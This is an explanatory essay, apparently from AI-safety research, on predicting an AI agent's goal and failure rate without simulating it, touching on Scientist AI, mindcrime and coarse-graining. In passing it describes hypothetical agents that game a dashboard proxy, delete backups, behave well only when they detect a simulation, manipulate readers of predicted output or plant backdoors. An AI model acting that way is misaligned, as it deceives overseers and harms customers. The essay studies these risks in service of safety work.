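# Predicting an AI agent's behavior without simulating its thinking

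## Why forecast an agent without running it

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Developers mostly learn what a new agent is like by building it and watching it work. Forecasting an agent without running it is an attempt to learn some of this earlier, including what goal the agent will pursue, how often it will fail, and how it will tend to act. This matters most for agents so capable that a trial run would itself be risky.

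Suppose a laboratory plans to train an agent to look after companies' servers. The plan sets out the practice tasks, the data and a scoring rule, under which the agent scores well whenever the monitoring dashboard shows no faults. Before spending anything on training, the laboratory wants to know whether the agent will learn to keep the servers healthy or to keep faults off the dashboard. It also wants to know how often, across all the jobs customers give it, the agent will do serious harm, such as wiping a customer's records to clear an alarm. The agent whose behavior is being forecast is the candidate agent, whether or not it has been trained yet, and the system or method that makes the forecast is the predictor.

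The candidate would be a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input (a message, a log file) into an output (a word, a command). The network's weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often many billions of them. Training usually starts with random weights, scores the network's outputs on a batch of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, and repeats. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes learning as a search for a function that does well by a training objective. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, and more than one goal can produce the same score. For example, an agent that aims at healthy servers and an agent that aims at a green dashboard act identically as long as the dashboard is accurate.

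For the same reason, the laboratory cannot rely on training the agent and then testing it. An agent can behave as intended through training and safety testing, then turn out in use to have learned a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Watching the agent for longer helps only to a limited extent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, derives upper and lower bounds on what a competent agent will do in new conditions, given records of what it did in old ones. The bounds are tight, so further analysis of the same records cannot narrow them without more assumptions about the agent.

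### Four questions about one agent

The laboratory could put questions to a predictor at four levels of detail.

| Question | A possible answer for the server agent |
|---|---|
| Goal class | It will aim to keep the dashboard green |
| Failure rate | It will do serious harm in 1 job out of 1,000 |
| Action in one situation | Faced with this full disk, it will delete the backups |
| Full chain of thought | Every step of reasoning on the way to deleting them |

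A goal class is a group of goals that a forecaster treats as one, such as "the intended goal" or "a proxy that matched it in training". Goal class and failure rate are aggregate properties, meaning facts about the agent's behavior over many situations. Most dispositions are too, such as what the agent would tend to do if someone tried to shut it down, even if nobody ever does.

An agent's failure rate is only meaningful relative to a probability distribution over situations, which lists the kinds of job the agent might meet and the share of the total each makes up. If faulty dashboards turn up in one job out of a thousand, an agent that relies on dashboards may look nearly harmless. If the same agent, with the same weights, works for a customer whose dashboards fail every week, its failure rate will be much higher.

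Conditional probability connects goal class to failure rate. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B holds. Suppose the laboratory puts the chance of the intended goal at 0.9 and the chance of the proxy at 0.1. Suppose also that an agent with the intended goal would do serious harm in one job per million, and an agent with the proxy in one job per thousand. Then:

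P(harm) = 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

That is about one job in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the proxy. The laboratory will get an agent with a rate of either one in a million or one in a thousand, and the average mostly reflects the laboratory's uncertainty about which. Learning more about the goal class would improve the forecast far more than estimating more precisely how often a well-meaning agent slips.

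Forecasters can sometimes answer broad questions about an agent's behavior even when they can't answer detailed ones. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games. That knowledge justified their belief that it was trying to win and going about it effectively. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, says that in such cases people can predict the consequences of the moves better than the moves themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to any agent that builds another. The builder has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will perceive, what internal state it will be in or what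 it will do.

The server laboratory has to infer the agent's goal class from a training plan. This is an important disadvantage compared with Deep Blue's programmers, who knew the goal class because they wrote the goal of winning into the program by hand.

### What is wrong with simulating the agent

The most direct method, step-by-step simulation, would answer all four questions. The predictor computes each of the agent's internal states and actions in order, just as running the agent would. The simulated chain of thought gives the action, actions across many simulated jobs give the failure rate, and the pattern of failures is good evidence about the goal. An untrained candidate has no weights yet, so the predictor would have to simulate the training as well.

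One worry about simulating an agent is that its output could manipulate the people who read it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictive model to predict another AI system. In the paper's main example, someone asks a model to predict a full solution to the AI alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) as it might appear a year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to produce one that fast, so the model may conclude that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. An accurate prediction would then contain the same manipulation. This could be dangerous even if the predictor is less capable than the AI it predicts. The paper compares such a predictor to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence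 would. That researcher has only human ability, but trusting them would still be foolish.

They also note that using a model to predict a future with AIs in it is only as safe as those AIs would be. The server laboratory has the same problem. It can safely read a simulated candidate's thoughts only if the candidate is trustworthy, which is what the laboratory was trying to find out.

Forecasting only a failure rate should help a good deal, because a single number leaves little room for persuasion, while a chain of thought might run to hundreds of pages of argument. The estimate could still be too low if the candidate agent worked out that it was in a simulation and behaved well for the length of the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar case, in which simulated humans notice inconsistencies in their world, conclude that they are simulated and start acting to influence the world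 outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem through an imaginary agent called Emmy, who must either reason "without spinning up intelligent subsystems" or find some way to keep them weak, contained or aligned with her own goals.

The simulation might also be a mind with interests of its own. In *Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that when an AI looks for the model that best predicts a human being, the best model may well be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. There could be a very large number of these simulations, because a predictor that compares rival hypotheses discards most of them. Yudkowsky imagines trillions of models that are people and that die when the evidence goes against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls moral harm done inside a computation "mindcrime". It is hard to know whether a model of a mind is itself a mind, or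 whether an AI agent has interests in the first place, but a laboratory that is unsure about either has a reason not to simulate its candidate a million times. *Mindcrime introduction*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, suggests as one remedy designing systems that do not model humans or other minds in great detail, which amounts to a moral case for coarse forecasts.

A predictor that simulates a candidate agent may also do as much computing as the agent would. Any predictor that gets the agent's actions exactly right has the agent's abilities at its disposal, including the dangerous ones. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with chess: anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.

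Simulation takes even more compute when the goal is to predict an aggregate property, such as a failure rate. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a predictor that relies on random simulated runs needs about 300,000 of them without a single failure. The compute can still be worthwhile when predicting a small sample is enough to get permission for many more runs. TurnTrout, an alignment researcher, once suggested requiring developers to predict a few hundred forward passes of a model (a forward pass is one computation from input to output), within some tolerance, before they could run millions. That rule assumes the model already exists, and it tests how well the developers understand single outputs. It would not reveal a harm that occurs once in 100,000 jobs.

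Asking a coarse question doesn't necessarily avoid the problems of simulating an agent, because a predictor can do a detailed calculation and still give a short answer. It could simulate the agent from beginning to end, report a failure rate of 0.001 and discard the rest. This would reduce the persuasion risk, but the simulation might still have created a mind, and someone would still have paid for the computing. Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to simulate the people who produce a text, and their immediate surroundings, more closely than distant parts of the world, because extra detail there improves its predictions. On that view, the level of detail depends much more on what makes the prediction accurate than on how the question is worded.

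### The Scientist AI proposal

In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would not itself be an agent. Its world model generates theories that causally explain the observed data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories according to their weights. LawZero, which is now building the system, gives a toy example in *The Case for Scientist AI*, where the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is a probability of 0.05.

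In the safety argument, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). They want to keep the intelligence. They limit the system's affordances to reporting probabilities, train it on a fixed body of data so that training rewards no preference about the world, and give it no memory between queries. They hold that a system can model agents without being one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a more formal design. Even if the distinction holds, a predictor with no goals might still arrive at its probability by simulating something that has them.

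Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up their research. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio had already sketched this idea in *AI Scientists*. The system could also help people design safe superintelligent agents, which would be more capable than any human. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio presents this as a sequence in which the path to safe agents may begin with non-agentic AI.

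A guardrail only has to assess the consequences of an action the agent has already proposed, so it can do much of its work without forecasting the agent. Forecasting matters more during design, when the agent does not exist yet and the useful questions are what goal it will have and how often it will do harm.

Bengio and colleagues discuss this use only briefly. They ask whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how, whether the assurances could be firm or only probabilistic, and whether some research path offers strong assurance at every step. They also give a good reason to want a non-agentic assistant for the job, since an untrustworthy agent might propose code with back doors that its users cannot detect. But they do not explain how the system would take a training plan and return a goal class or a failure rate. The closest they come is suggesting,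 in their discussion of guardrails, that a Scientist AI could evaluate an agent's policy during training and flag dangerous cases, though by then the agent partly exists.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that a system that only observes cannot work out what causes what, because correlations fit several causal stories and choosing between them takes actions or prior assumptions. This objection seems weaker for forecasting candidate agents than for the proposal as a whole, because laboratories change their training plans and record the results, so the predictor can learn from actions it did not take itself. It is unclear how far those records can help predict the behavior of an agent much more capable than its predecessors. Access could also be a problem. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues,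 suggests that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave, to prevent misuse, so the server laboratory would need a less restricted version.

Suppose a laboratory gets a predictor and enters the statement "An agent trained on this plan will do serious harm in more than one job per 100,000." The predictor returns a probability of 0.1. It may have based that figure on general facts about training plans and the agents they produce, or it may have run the agent. Can a predictor use only the general facts and still predict the agent's goal class and failure rate accurately enough for a laboratory to act on?

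## What it takes to instantiate an agent

A predictor instantiates a candidate agent when some physical process inside the predictor has the causal organization of the agent's computation, so that the agent is in effect running. A laboratory that wants to avoid this needs a way to tell when it has happened. Philosophers have long argued over what it takes for a physical object to carry out a particular computation. Some concluded that more or less any object carries out any computation. If they were right, the laboratory could not prevent the agent from running, because ordinary objects such as rocks would already be running it.

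### Why a rock does not run a program

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of this argument in 1988. He compares a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock that sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because its surroundings keep disturbing it slightly. Putnam groups the rock's states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes under the label A and the rest under B. Under that labeling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does, and the same method works for any machine that takes no input. John Searle similarly claimed that someone could interpret the wall behind him as running the word processor WordStar.

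The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labeling captures only a trace, the list of states a machine goes through on one occasion. A machine's rules also cover the states it does not enter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this with multiplication. A device that gives 9 for 3 × 3 on one occasion is multiplying only if it would also have given the right answer to other multiplication problems.

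Chalmers sets out the requirement formally in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). Each of a machine's rules has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that in state S, with input I, the machine moves to state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping f, from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the machine's, that meets the following condition for every rule:

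If the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

The words "every" and "reliably" exclude the rock, because Putnam's labeling doesn't guarantee that the rock would still have gone from state A to state B if a truck had driven past at 12:03.

Chalmers shows that this definition is still too weak, using the example of a program that prints zero whatever number it receives and another that checks whether the number is prime, then prints zero either way. If someone adds a dial and a record of all past inputs to the first program, it technically satisfies the definition for the second. This would be a serious flaw in a test for predictors, because anything that got the candidate's outputs right and kept a log could count as running the candidate.

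Chalmers's remedy is to divide the machine's state into parts, such as memory cells or neurons, and require each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A machine with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, then imposes at least 10^1000 conditions, which very few objects will meet by accident. Fake implementations remain possible in theory, but each of their parts has to keep a record of every other part. A fake version of a three-part machine triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers thinks these fakes shouldn't count either, but he leaves open the exact rule that would exclude them.

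Researchers can test claims of this kind on neural networks by changing a value inside a network and checking whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard build their account of implementation on such tests in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). These tests also face the triviality problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping. They also got a perfect score matching language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models could not do.

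A laboratory that searches a predictor for a hidden copy of its candidate could find one almost anywhere if its search tool is powerful enough, because the complexity would be in the mapping. If it allows only simple mappings, such as rotations of the network's internal values, it will avoid most false alarms but may miss an agent that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues count even the loosest mappings as implementation, but they argue that only some mappings help anyone predict what a system will do with new inputs. If researchers think they have found the candidate inside a predictor, they can check by using what they found to forecast its response to a server fault they have not yet tried.

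Some writers still hold that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. Alexander Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that a physical process counts as symbolic computation only once a conscious observer has divided it into meaningful states, so AI can simulate consciousness but cannot have it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates Putnam's argument to attack the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a position close to Chalmers's. It holds that a simulation must physically realize the causal organization of its target. Arbitrarily labeling an object's states is not enough, because the object does not respond to interventions as the target would.

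This dispute about consciousness bears on whether a simulated candidate could suffer, but much less on whether it would be dangerous. A program with access to a customer's records can delete them whether or not it is conscious.

### Three claims and five predictors

"The predictor contains the agent" can mean three things. The first is that the predictor represents the candidate, meaning it holds information about the candidate and uses it to make forecasts. The second is that the predictor runs this candidate, with the causal organization just described. The third is that the predictor runs some agent or mind, which might not closely resemble the candidate. Every useful predictor represents its candidate at least loosely, so the laboratory has to worry about the other two claims. In the five methods below, one of these two can be true without the other.

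| Method | Runs the candidate? | Runs some agent or mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of past failure rates | No | No |
| Regression on training data | No | No |
| Calculation over all inputs at once | Not if the inputs vary widely | Probably not, but hard to rule out |
| Language model writing the agent's thoughts | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Full run | Yes | Yes, since the candidate is an agent |

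A table of past failure rates might list, for each type of training plan, the share of jobs in which the resulting agents did serious harm. The predictor finds the row closest to the candidate's training plan and reads off the rate. No part of this process corresponds to the candidate noticing a full disk or deciding what to do about it. The agents behind the table did run, though, so the method is safe today partly because someone already took the risk of running them.

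A different table would list an agent's response to every possible sequence of inputs. Under Chalmers's final definition, this table would not run the agent either, because it lacks the agent's interacting parts. But it would be just as destructive as the agent if someone connected it to real servers.

A regression is a formula fitted to earlier cases. The laboratory might find that failure rates rise by a certain amount for each extra percentage point of practice tasks with a faulty dashboard. The formula supports claims about what would have happened with different training data, but those claims are about how data relates to failures across many agents. It has no variable for anything that one agent sees or thinks, and its arithmetic is too simple to hide any other computation. If the laboratory replaced the formula with a large neural network trained to do the same job, the inputs and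 outputs would be just as coarse, but it would be much harder to know what the network computed in between.

A calculation over all inputs at once starts from the candidate's weights. The predictor feeds in a probability distribution over log files, rather than a single file, and estimates layer by layer how the network's internal values will be distributed. This can involve a separate quantity for every neuron, so it is far more detailed than a regression, but it need not contain the candidate's response to any particular file. For example, if a neuron's value is 0 for half of the files and 10 for the other half, the calculation may carry forward the average of 5, a value the neuron doesn't have for any of the files.

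The answer changes as the distribution narrows. If only one log file is possible, the averages become exact values and the calculation becomes an ordinary run. A predictor could also cover all the inputs by running the candidate on each in turn, which the laboratory wants to avoid. Yudkowsky warns that, for minds in general, a part of a model that its designer labels "abstract" is still in the computation, and the system of interacting parts may still be sentient.

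The language model is the hardest case. Suppose a laboratory describes the server agent in a prompt and has the model write out the agent's thoughts in the first person. The model has its own weights, so it isn't running the candidate at the level of individual neurons. But the process has a sort of causal structure that Putnam's rock lacks. Each thought the model writes becomes input for the next, so an early plan to silence an alarm shapes what follows, and a different fault would have led to a different plan.

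Chalmers allows that one physical system can support two minds, as a computer might if it ran two sufficiently complex AI programs. He uses this to answer Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. Chalmers argues that the person's brain is one causal system and the changing marks on paper are another. By the same reasoning, a language model and a character it writes could be two systems. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir treats such cases as a reason to doubt that the right computation is enough for a mind. In the laboratory's case, the character will be closer to the candidate itself if the candidate does most of its reasoning in text, or if both come from the same underlying model.

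On Chalmers's account, a saved transcript of an agent's thoughts does not instantiate the agent, just as a videotape of a person's life is not a person. Some philosophers doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances can matter so much. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop argues only that every open physical system reproduces the trace of a program over a limited period, which avoids Chalmers's objection to the stronger claim. Tim Maudlin had earlier asked how disabling a part that was idle at the time could change a system's experience. If they are right that unused possibilities make no difference to experience, it is harder to explain why replaying a stored run would be morally better than running the agent. In either case, the transcript can manipulate whoever reads it.

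A full run computes each of the candidate's states in order. Using simulated servers limits the damage, but the agent still runs. Chalmers points out that a simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane, because hurricanes need wind and air, but that a simulation does preserve any property that depends only on causal organization. Planning is plausibly such a property. If so, a candidate in a simulated server room would really be planning, even if it could only delete simulated records.

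### How people predict one another

Philosophers and psychologists have had a similar argument about how people predict each other's behavior. Suppose Anna predicts that Ben will turn down a job. According to "theory theory", she draws on a body of information about minds, most of which she may be unable to put into words. According to "simulation theory", she imagines herself in Ben's position and uses her own decision-making to predict his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes the first method as rich in information and driven by theory, and the second as poor in information and driven by a mental process.

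Jane Heal, who defends a version of simulation theory, compares the simulator to an engineer with a wind tunnel. An engineer who is confident that a model aircraft behaves like the real one can test the model and measure the result without a theory of every detail of the airflow. In the same way, Anna can rely on her mind being similar to Ben's.

Stich and Nichols replied in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997) that this comparison covers two different processes. Sometimes a person predicts another by getting into the same situation. Stich can predict Nichols's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum himself, and nobody disputes that people do this. A much more controversial proposal is that people feed pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making system, take the result "off-line" so that they don't act on it, and report it as a prediction.

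Stich and Nichols's evidence against the second proposal comes from cases in which people predict badly. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for more money to sell it than people who had been handed one. When other people watched videos of the two situations, those who saw the seller choose a ticket did not predict a higher price. In a study by Loewenstein and Adler, people imagined owning a mug and predicted what price they would ask for it, then asked for more once they received it. Stich and Nichols argue that people who ran their own decision-making on the right pretend inputs should have reproduced these effects, while people who relied on a theory would miss any effect the theory left out.

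Heal answers that a false belief can spoil a simulation too. It can supply the wrong inputs, affect the process through the predictor's mood, or lead the predictor to override the result. Stich and Nichols accept this but note that Heal agrees the experiments still need explaining. They also think the two-sided debate is a mistake. Someone might simulate what another person will come to believe, then use a theory to predict what that person will do. Even someone who predicts only from a theory probably fills the gaps by assuming that other people share the predictor's beliefs. Stich and Nichols conclude that "simulation" covers too many different processes to be a useful category.

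An AI predictor could also be a hybrid that uses general facts about training to forecast a candidate's goal, then writes out the candidate's thoughts to see what that goal leads to in a difficult case. The laboratory would have to examine the second stage separately, because it could be harmful even if the first stage were harmless. A predictor can also run an agent other than the one it is predicting. If simulation theory is right, Anna does this when she uses her own decision-making to predict Ben.

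First-person language is weak evidence of simulation. Daniel Dennett objected that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagined would depend on how much physics he knew. Alvin Goldman replied, according to the encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory*, that some simulations depend on theory in this way, while others depend on a process that resembles the target. A language model that writes "I will delete the backups" could be running either kind of simulation.

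The predictor's mistakes may be more informative. If it reproduces odd habits of the candidate that appear nowhere in its data, this is some evidence of a similar process inside it. It is more likely to be relying on general information if it misses exactly those habits. But a missed habit does not prove that no simulation took place, because Heal's points about false beliefs also apply here.

### Mindcrime and the nonperson test

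The laboratory could commit what Bostrom calls mindcrime even by running a model that differs from the candidate agent in many ways, because that model could still be a mind.

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard he calls a nonperson predicate, a test that takes a program and returns either 0, meaning the program is definitely not a person, or 1, meaning it might be. The test must never return 0 for a person, but it can return 1 for any number of programs that aren't people.

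A one-sided test is enough because the laboratory only needs a supply of programs it can safely run. A false clearance could end a life, which is worse than losing a useful program to a false alarm. The laboratory can also combine several tests and run a program if any of them returns 0, as long as each test is reliable when it returns 0. Building these tests would not require a complete explanation of consciousness, only enough understanding to recognize some cases where it is absent.

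It is easy to write a test that never clears a person, because the test can simply refuse to clear any program. It is much harder to write one that clears useful programs. Yudkowsky wanted to clear programs that model human beings accurately, and he admits that he has no nontrivial test. The test also has to work without running the program. Butnaru, a commenter on the proposal, points out that judging a program by watching its behavior could itself be mindcrime. Giving the problem to an advanced AI raises the same difficulty, because the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious.

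The server laboratory may have an easier task than the one Yudkowsky set himself, because it wants a failure rate and may be able to get one from a program that nobody would seriously suspect of being a person. Any sensible test for ruling out personhood should clear a table lookup or a ten-term regression. The test would probably return "don't know" for a large language model that writes out an agent's thoughts, and a better test would be most valuable in such cases.

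It also matters which minds the test covers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish sentience, the capacity to feel things like pain, from sapience, which includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. They hold that sentience is enough for some moral status, which is why it is wrong to hurt a mouse without a strong reason. A test for self-awareness alone could therefore miss a program that suffers. Even a perfect test would not show whether a program is dangerous, because a program that is definitely not a person could still be very good at deceiving people.

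### What a small compute budget rules out

The laboratory might try to avoid this by limiting the predictor to, say, a thousandth of the arithmetic operations that one run of the candidate takes. Any process with the same causal organization as the run, down to the single operation, needs a counterpart for every operation in it. The predictor can supply counterparts for at most one operation in a thousand, so it cannot contain that run.

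This argument is sound, but it excludes less than it seems to. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. If the candidate has 200 billion weights and handles 100,000 tokens in a job, one run takes about 4 × 10^16 operations. The predictor's share is 4 × 10^13, which is enough to do either of the following:

- run the full candidate for the first 100 tokens of the job;
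- run a model with 200 million weights for the whole job.

The first option actually runs the candidate, but only briefly. The second could be a compressed agent, a smaller program that pursues similar goals by similar reasoning. Many of the candidate's operations may contribute little to its thinking. If so, a smaller program could omit them and preserve most of that thinking.

The laboratory also has to set the compute limit relative to a single run of the agent. Estimating a failure rate might take 300,000 simulated jobs, and a thousandth of that compute would be enough for 300 complete runs. The laboratory needs to check the computing used to build the predictor separately, because the developers could have run similar agents at that stage.

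A prediction can be accurate even if it takes little compute. Chalmers's prime-testing program is an extreme example. It may do an enormous amount of computation, but anyone who knows that it always prints zero can predict its output perfectly with almost none. Heavy use of compute is also poor evidence that an agent is present, because a predictor could use all of it to sort records.

A compute limit is therefore a one-sided test, like Yudkowsky's, but for the much narrower claim that a predictor did not run the whole candidate at full detail. To rule out every mind, the laboratory would have to know how small a mind can be, and Yudkowsky raises the possibility that minds much simpler than a human's could be sentient. To rule out every dangerous agent, it would have to know how little computing a capable manipulator needs. The laboratory can get more protection by also restricting the kind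 of program the predictor may use. With the same 4 × 10^13 operations, a predictor could fit a regression to the records of earlier agents or have a small language model play the part of the candidate, and only the second raises the question of whether the predictor is running a mind or an agent.

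## When a coarse description can predict by itself

A regression on training data keeps only a few numbers about each agent, which works only if the details it ignores don't change the answer. More precisely, a coarse description can predict by itself when its present state determines its next state, or the probabilities of its next state, whatever the missing details are.

### The commuting condition

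A process starts at some whole number and adds 1 at every step. Someone who knows only whether the number is odd or even can predict whether it will be odd or even a million steps later, because each step switches it from one to the other. Knowing only the first digit isn't enough to reliably predict the first digit one step later. Both 18 and 19 start with 1, but adding 1 gives 19 and 20, which start with different digits.

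Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, write the general condition as an equation:

π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every state x

The full state of the system, or microstate, is x. The detailed rule φ takes each microstate to the next. The coarse-graining π assigns each microstate to a broader macrostate, much as "odd" covers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The coarse rule ψ takes each macrostate to the next. The left side of the equation applies the detailed rule and then coarse-grains the result, while the right side coarse-grains first and then applies the coarse rule. If the two sides agree for every x, the operations commute, and applying the equation t times gives π(φᵗ(x)) = ψᵗ(π(x)). A predictor that knows the starting macrostate can then run the coarse rule for any number of steps without tracking the microstate.

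Atay and colleagues use this condition to distinguish a scale from a level. A scale is a resolution at which someone measures a system, and anyone can choose a lower one. A level has its own rule, stated in its own terms, and a system may have no such rule at the chosen resolution. An uninformative description can also meet the condition. If π puts every microstate into a single macrostate, the equation holds, but the forecast is only that the system will be in some state.

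The server laboratory could apply the condition in two places. During a job, x is everything in the agent's memory, φ produces the agent's next step, and π might record only whether the agent has broken a rule. During training, x is the full list of weights, φ is one training update, and π gives the goal class. Defining a coarse description doesn't guarantee that its current value determines its next one. Two networks might both count as having learned the dashboard proxy, yet the next batch of examples could push one back toward the intended goal and leave the other unchanged.

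### An agent with two compliant states

For a process that involves chance, the coarse rule has to give the right probabilities. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Suppose the server agent has three inner states: planning a repair, planning to hide the fault, and having committed a violation. In the first two it is compliant, because it has not broken any rules yet. The laboratory can't see which plan the agent has, and wants to know the probability that it will get through 50 steps without a violation.

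If both plans lead to a violation with probability 0.02 per step, the answer is simple:

P(no violation in 50 steps) = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The laboratory does not need to know the agent's plan, or how often the agent switches between plans.

Now suppose that the agent keeps the plan it starts with, and that each step leads to a violation with probability 0.001 under the repair plan and 0.2 under the hiding plan. The probability of 50 steps without a violation is then 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, under the repair plan and 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001, under the hiding plan.

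A laboratory that considers the two plans equally likely might average the two rates to get 0.1005, then calculate the chance of fifty steps without a violation as 0.8995⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The correct figure is about 0.48, the average of the chances under each plan. The first calculation wrongly treats the average rate as constant. Most agents with the hiding plan commit a violation early, so the longer an agent complies, the more likely it is to have the repair plan. The chance of a violation at the next step is about 0.10 at the start, 0.02 after ten clean steps and 0.003 after twenty.

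Atay and colleagues call this a memory effect. When the coarse description has no rule of its own, its past states can contain information that its present state lacks. The laboratory could correct the forecast by counting clean steps, or by adding the agent's plan to the coarse description. Adding enough detail always works, because the full description contains everything needed to predict its next state, but each addition brings the predictor closer to a step-by-step simulation.

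A Markov chain is lumpable for a particular grouping of its states if the grouped process is still a Markov chain, whatever the starting state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell showed that this happens exactly when, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second. The agent with two equal rates meets this condition, but the agent with unequal rates does not. Merging states typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes.

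Whether a chain is lumpable can depend on the question being asked. Suppose both plans lead to a violation with probability 0.02, but the violation is deleting backups under the repair plan and silencing alarms under the hiding plan. The laboratory could then forecast violations without knowing the plan, but it would need to know the plan to forecast deletions.

The condition doesn't have to hold exactly. If the two rates are 0.019 and 0.021, the probability of 50 clean steps is between 0.35 and 0.38, which is close enough for many purposes. Atay and colleagues suggest measuring the largest gap between the two sides of the commuting equation. They also measure how much information the full state adds to a forecast based on the macrostate alone. For the agent with rates of 0.001 and 0.2 and equally likely plans, this is about 0.1 bits at the first step, where one bit is the information in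 a fair coin flip. Missing even this little information makes the forecast over 50 steps wrong by a factor of almost a hundred.

Symmetry is one of the few general reasons to expect a grouping to work. Suppose a laboratory ran 20 identical copies of an agent, each equally likely to influence any other. Swapping two copies would not change the prediction, so the laboratory could track how many copies had committed a violation and ignore which ones. This would reduce about a million arrangements to 21 counts. Symmetry is less likely to help inside a single agent, because the neurons of a trained network mostly have different functions.

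Without symmetry, someone has to search for the grouping. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) describes finding and checking the right grouping as the main challenge. There are 115,975 ways to group ten states and about 5 × 10¹³ ways to group twenty. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (Jacobi and Görnerup, 2007) points out that this makes the definition of lumpability little use for finding groupings, even in moderately sized chains, and offers a better test based on the eigenvectors of the table of transition probabilities. But nobody could write out such a table for all the internal states of a large neural network.

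### Irreducible processes

Predicting some processes seems to take almost as many steps of computation as the processes themselves. Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). The motion of an idealized planet is reducible, because a formula gives its position at any future date. Finding the state of an irreducible system after a million steps takes roughly a million steps of computation, even for someone who knows the rules and the starting state perfectly.

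Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, is a row of cells that are each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight color patterns, and a rule assigns a next color to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The eight assigned colors, read as a binary number, give the rule its name.

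| Old pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their behavior. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns, class 3 rules look random, and class 4 rules mix order and randomness. He conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

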